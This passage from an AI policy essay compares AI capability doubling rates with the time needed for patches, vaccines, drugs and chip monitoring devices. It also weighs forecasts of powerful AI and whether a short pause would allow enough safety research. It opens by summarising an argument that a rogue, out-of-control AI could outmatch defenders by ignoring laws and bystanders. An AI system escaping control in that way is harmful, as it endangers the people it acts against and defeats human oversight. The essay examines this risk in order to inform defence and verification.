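Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considered the hardest version of the problem in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He was pessimistic that well-behaved AIs could protect people after somebody else lost control of an AI, because destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. A rogue AI can also ignore the laws and bystanders that defenders have to respect, and defenders may not trust their own AI enough to let it act quickly. On this view, a science-only AI could design excellent filters and vaccines and still leave the defenders at a disadvantage.

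### Comparing the clocks

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, this is how many doublings would fit into some of the delays discussed earlier and the development of one new device:

| Process | Length | Doublings in software | Doublings in cybersecurity |
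|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch a flaw under attack | 43 days | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Moderna's vaccine, from virus sequence to authorisation | 342 days | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Designing and testing one kind of secure monitoring device | Up to 2 years | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| A drug, from animal tests to approval | 11.5 years | 20 | 28 |
| Electric motors in American factories, from under 5 to just over 50 per cent | 20 years | 34 | 48 |

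The last two rows cover periods too long to project sensibly, since almost no trend continues for that many doublings. Each doubling in ability also needn't add the same amount of danger. But an ordinary drug programme started now would finish after many of the dates people give for powerful AI.

Those dates vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. These forecasts differ partly because they describe different events. People also disagree about what would happen next. Fist and colleagues see evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but are less sure how much automation would speed up AI progress or whether it would create severe risks.

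Even a slow treatment for the brain might arrive in time if the later forecasts for dangerous AI are right, but almost nothing that needs new biology will be ready if it comes in 2028. Of the options, verification depends least on new inventions and most on politics, since inspectors could start within months if governments agreed.

### Would a few extra years be enough?

Supporters of a short delay argue that AI could do much of the remaining safety research, so people would need only a few years to supervise and check it. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. But they don't think anyone should count on that, because early AIs may be too weak to solve the safety problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

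The value of a delay depends on how fast safety research moves. If researchers have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a reliable method, they have a 41 per cent chance of finding one within five years and an 88 per cent chance within twenty. If AI help raises the yearly chance to 30 per cent, they have an 83 per cent chance within five years. These yearly chances are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

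A short delay could also make a longer one possible. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That is too long for an American pause, which might last six months, but could fit within the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect from a joint American and Chinese pause. With the devices in place, the two governments would have a better chance of extending the agreement to everyone else.
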